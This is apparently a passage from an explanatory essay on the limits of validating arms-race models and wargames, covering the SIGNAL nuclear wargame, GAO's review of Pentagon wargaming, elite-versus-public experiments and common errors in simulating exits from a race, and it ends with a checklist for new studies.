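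A model's fit to past data is weak evidence that it can predict an exit. Suppose two rivals have each raised military spending by 10 per cent a year for four years, from $100 billion to about $146 billion. One model assumes that each rival copies the other's growth rate from the year before. Another assumes that each raises its spending by 10 per cent a year for domestic reasons, whatever the other does. Both models match the record exactly, but if one rival froze its spending, only the first would predict that the other would do the same a year later.

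If one rival freezes its spending in a model where the rivals copy each other, the other raises its spending once more, to $161 billion, and stops. If domestic pressure drives spending instead, the other's spending reaches $236 billion within five years. To tell the two models apart, an analyst would need a past case in which one side changed course alone.

Wargames have the same problem. Small Wars Journal's *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* suggests testing a game on a battle whose outcome is known, but cautions that reproducing that outcome would not confirm every simplifying assumption.

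### Can anyone prove a model right?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean proving that a model is true, not checking that a country is keeping an agreement. Such proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside can affect the answer. A model of groundwater or the climate is open because its input data are incomplete, its measurements depend on further assumptions, and something it leaves out can always affect the result.

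Arms races are open in the same way. Suppose a model predicts that sharing information will end a race. If the race continues, the model may be wrong, or a third country may have joined. If the race ends, sharing information may have worked, or a recession may have forced both sides to stop. A model's errors can also cancel out, so one that exaggerates how strongly rivals react but understates their domestic reasons for arming might match their budgets perfectly.

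Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with data can only partly confirm a model, although agreement across more, and more varied, cases gives stronger support. They cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater forecasts against later events. None of the forecasts was accurate. In several cases, the modellers had relied on records too short to show the full range of conditions. Records of military AI cover only a few years, and nearly all of them come from a period of growth.

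Many simulation specialists reply that a model only has to be good enough for a stated purpose. Davis and colleagues took this view of models for a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which were meant to show compliance with federal rules. Oreskes and colleagues object that the rules themselves might be inadequate, and that somebody has to decide what counts as good enough. Rykiel (1996) noted that ecologists were also divided, with some considering validation essential and others thinking it impossible.

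The reply is convincing when the purpose is narrow and the analyst sets the standard in advance. Showing that a proposal can fail takes only one believable case, which is much easier than showing that it will work, because that requires ruling out every believable way it could fail. Kent's arithmetic on missile zones showed that a proposal could fail without forecasting anything the Soviet Union would do. Oreskes and colleagues accept a similar role for models, which they consider most useful for challenging existing ideas and showing where better data would help. So in practice the two sides disagree less about how to use models than about whether to call them valid.

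### Do experts play differently?

A wargame's validity depends partly on who plays it, because much of the behaviour comes from the players. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that wargames have more ecological validity than surveys, meaning that behaviour in them is closer to behaviour in the real world. Their reasons are that players are immersed, interact with one another and face the consequences of their decisions, and that expert players resemble real decision-makers. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, replies that doing better than a survey may not be enough, since no game can reproduce the stress of a decision that could kill millions.

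The evidence on whether experts play differently is mixed. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 games of SIGNAL, an online wargame in which three players run fictional countries, two of them with nuclear weapons. Players who had worked in national security, or who said they knew about nuclear issues, used nuclear weapons about as often as everyone else. However, each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that someone would use a high-yield weapon by about 40 per cent. Many of the players came from a university laboratory or Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, so the results may not apply to senior officials.

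A broader comparison by Joshua Kertzer, also from 2022, covered 26 studies that each ran the same experiment on both political elites and ordinary people. The two groups responded differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, point out that few of the experiments had a clear effect on anyone, and the groups will look alike if an experiment affects neither.

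| Comparisons | Elites and public responded differently |
|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 19 of 162 (12%) |
| After removing unsuitable comparisons and merging similar ones | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Only those with a clear effect on the public | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Only those with a clear effect on elites | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The last two figures are probably too high, because choosing experiments that had a large effect on one group favours those in which the groups differed partly by chance. They are still a good reason not to assume that students can stand in for ministers.

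An expert in one subject may be a beginner in another and not realise it. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009) warns that people in the bottom quarter for ability tend to rate themselves above average. A former ambassador, for example, may understand crisis diplomacy but misjudge how quickly engineers could change a drone's software. A game about a cap on autonomy therefore needs both diplomats and engineers.

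### Do the results repeat?

The SIGNAL study shows how much a finding can depend on the method. In about half the games, the nuclear powers also had more specialised nuclear weapons, including low-yield ones. A player used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of games, with or without the extra weapons. Reddie and Goldblum then surveyed 208 people about similar situations. About 33 per cent recommended nuclear use when the extra weapons were unavailable, compared with 64 per cent when they were available.

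Neither result shows what real leaders would do. Even with 425 games, the extra weapons could have raised or lowered nuclear use by about eight percentage points without the researchers detecting it. The end of the game also affected the results, since in about one game in ten, players used nuclear weapons only in the final round, after which nobody could retaliate.

Pentagon wargames are harder to compare. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the US government's audit office (GAO), found records spread across separate systems with no common reporting standard, which makes it harder to compare games about the same adversary. Some officials did not know that the Pentagon had a central repository. The Pentagon accepted all ten of the review's recommendations, but GAO still lists seven as open, including the one on sharing data.

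Officials told GAO that wargames are not predictive, that no single game should justify a major decision, and that designers can steer a game towards a conclusion chosen in advance. One military command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a game to promote systems it was selling. Even a game that nobody has steered can lead to conflicting reports, because participants draw different lessons from it. Becca Wasser of CNAS makes this point in Gordon's article *Pentagon needs to do better job of tracking wargames, report finds* and recommends combining games with other research.

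Realism also makes a game harder to repeat. Free negotiation and a human umpire make it more like diplomacy, but every game then differs, so researchers struggle to tell what caused a result. SIGNAL has fixed rules, invented countries and no umpire, yet its players still asked one another for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and they made and broke alliances. Strict rules therefore leave some room for diplomacy. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* compares this to the room chess leaves for creativity.

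The number of players involves a similar trade-off. In May 2022 GAO observed a navy logistics game that produced one outcome from over 200 participants, while 200 people could have played 66 three-player games. But large teams have factions and chains of command, as governments do. Reddie and Goldblum left open whether ten-player games would develop differently from three-player ones, and Reddie's slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament, still listed the number of players as an open question.

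Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise wargame designers to aim for realism, not prediction. Tecott thinks this undersells wargaming, because repeating a well-designed game many times could change what researchers believe about the probable effect of one factor. A series of games might show, for example, that inspections make players more willing to hold back, even if it could not predict whether the United States and China would do so.

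### Four errors in modelling exits

A model may produce an exit only because its rules guarantee one. Suppose trust starts at zero and rises by 10 points for every year of talks, and the rivals stop racing when it reaches 50. Every run with talks then ends in an exit after five years. If each year of talks were equally likely to add or remove 10 points, only 11 per cent of runs would reach an exit within ten years. An analyst can check for a built-in exit by changing the rule and seeing whether runs still reach one.

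Organisers can also fix the outcome of a wargame during play. In Millennium Challenge, an American exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy force and sank much of the American fleet. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. A similar intervention in a game about arms control might rescue an agreement that the players had broken.

A simulation that leaves out the harm an off-ramp could cause can make it look safer than it is. Suppose two rivals tell each other where their AI command centres are, and this cuts the yearly risk of accidental war from 2 to 1 per cent. Over ten years, the risk falls from 18 to 10 per cent. But the disclosure also gives each side a list of targets. If that adds a 1.5 per cent yearly risk of deliberate attack, the ten-year risk of war rises to 22 per cent, which is higher than the 18 per cent without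 the off-ramp.

Nobody knows how large the added risk really is, but an analyst can calculate that in this case it would cancel the benefit at one percentage point a year. The TNO simulation needed this kind of test because it left out retaliation for denial.

A simulated exit can mislead when the analyst measures the race by something the policy changes directly. Suppose an analyst defines an arms race as a 50 per cent rise in drone numbers within five years, then tests a treaty that freezes those numbers. The treaty will end every race by definition, even if each side makes its drones 10 per cent more effective every year and so increases the strength of its fleet by 61 per cent in five years. A better test would also measure something the treaty does not fix, such as how closely each side's improvements follow the other's.

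The share of model runs that end in a race depends on the range of inputs the analyst chooses, so it can't simply be treated as the probability of a race. In one hypothetical model, a race starts whenever rivals respond to each other's purchases in under three years. The analyst doesn't know the true response time, so the computer draws it at random from between one and six years, with every value equally likely. A race starts in 40 per cent of runs. If the analyst extends the range to 11 years to include very slow governments, the share falls to 20 per cent, although neither the world nor the rule that starts a race has changed.

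The share changes again if the analyst keeps the original range but draws the number of responses per year instead of the years per response:

| What the computer draws evenly | Runs that become races |
|---|---|
| Response time, from 1 to 6 years | 40% |
| Response time, from 1 to 11 years | 20% |
| Responses per year, from one-sixth to one | 80% |

The three-year threshold is the only finding that doesn't depend on the range the analyst starts with. To turn it into a probability, the analyst would need evidence of how quickly real governments respond. If 30 per cent of comparable governments responded in under three years, the model would give a 30 per cent chance of a race.

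Changing how a simulation draws its random inputs can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the first policy prevents races when rivals take between two and three years to respond, and the second prevents them when rivals take less than 1.8 years. If the simulation draws response times evenly from one to six years, the first policy prevents races in 20 per cent of runs and the second in 16 per cent. If it draws the number of responses per year evenly over the same range, the first still prevents races in 20 per cent of runs, but the second does so in 53 per cent. Analysts should therefore test a ranking of policies as carefully as any single percentage.

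### A checklist for a new study

How much evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. One believable run is enough to show that a draft treaty has a loophole, but a study claiming that the treaty would end a race has to satisfy nearly every item below. The CSIS crisis games can support a claim about how information affects players, but not one about whether rivals can reach an agreement, because the rival was scripted.

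| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| What counts as an exit? | A definition set before the study began, including how long the exit must last |
| Does the structure match the world? | Records or outside experts that support each main link, with guesses marked as guesses |
| Does the model reproduce past cases? | Results for several rivalries, including some that did not end, chosen in advance and not used to build the model |
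| Could the study have found no exit? | Runs or games in which the policy failed, and results with its assumed effect removed |
| Can the rival respond? | A live opponent, or rules that let the rival retaliate, cheat or find substitutes |
| Could the off-ramp do harm? | At least one harmful effect, and the size at which it would cancel the benefit |
| Does the policy directly change the measure of a race? | The same conclusion from a second measure that the policy does not set |
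| Does the conclusion survive other assumptions? | Results with different ranges and ways of drawing the numbers, and a list of the assumptions that reverse the conclusion |
| What do the percentages mean? | Evidence of how likely each input is, or else thresholds in place of probabilities |
| If it is a wargame, who played and how often? | The number of separate games, how the organisers chose players, a comparison group and a record of the umpire's rulings |
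| Can others repeat it? | Published rules, data and code, and a similar result from a team with no stake in the answer |
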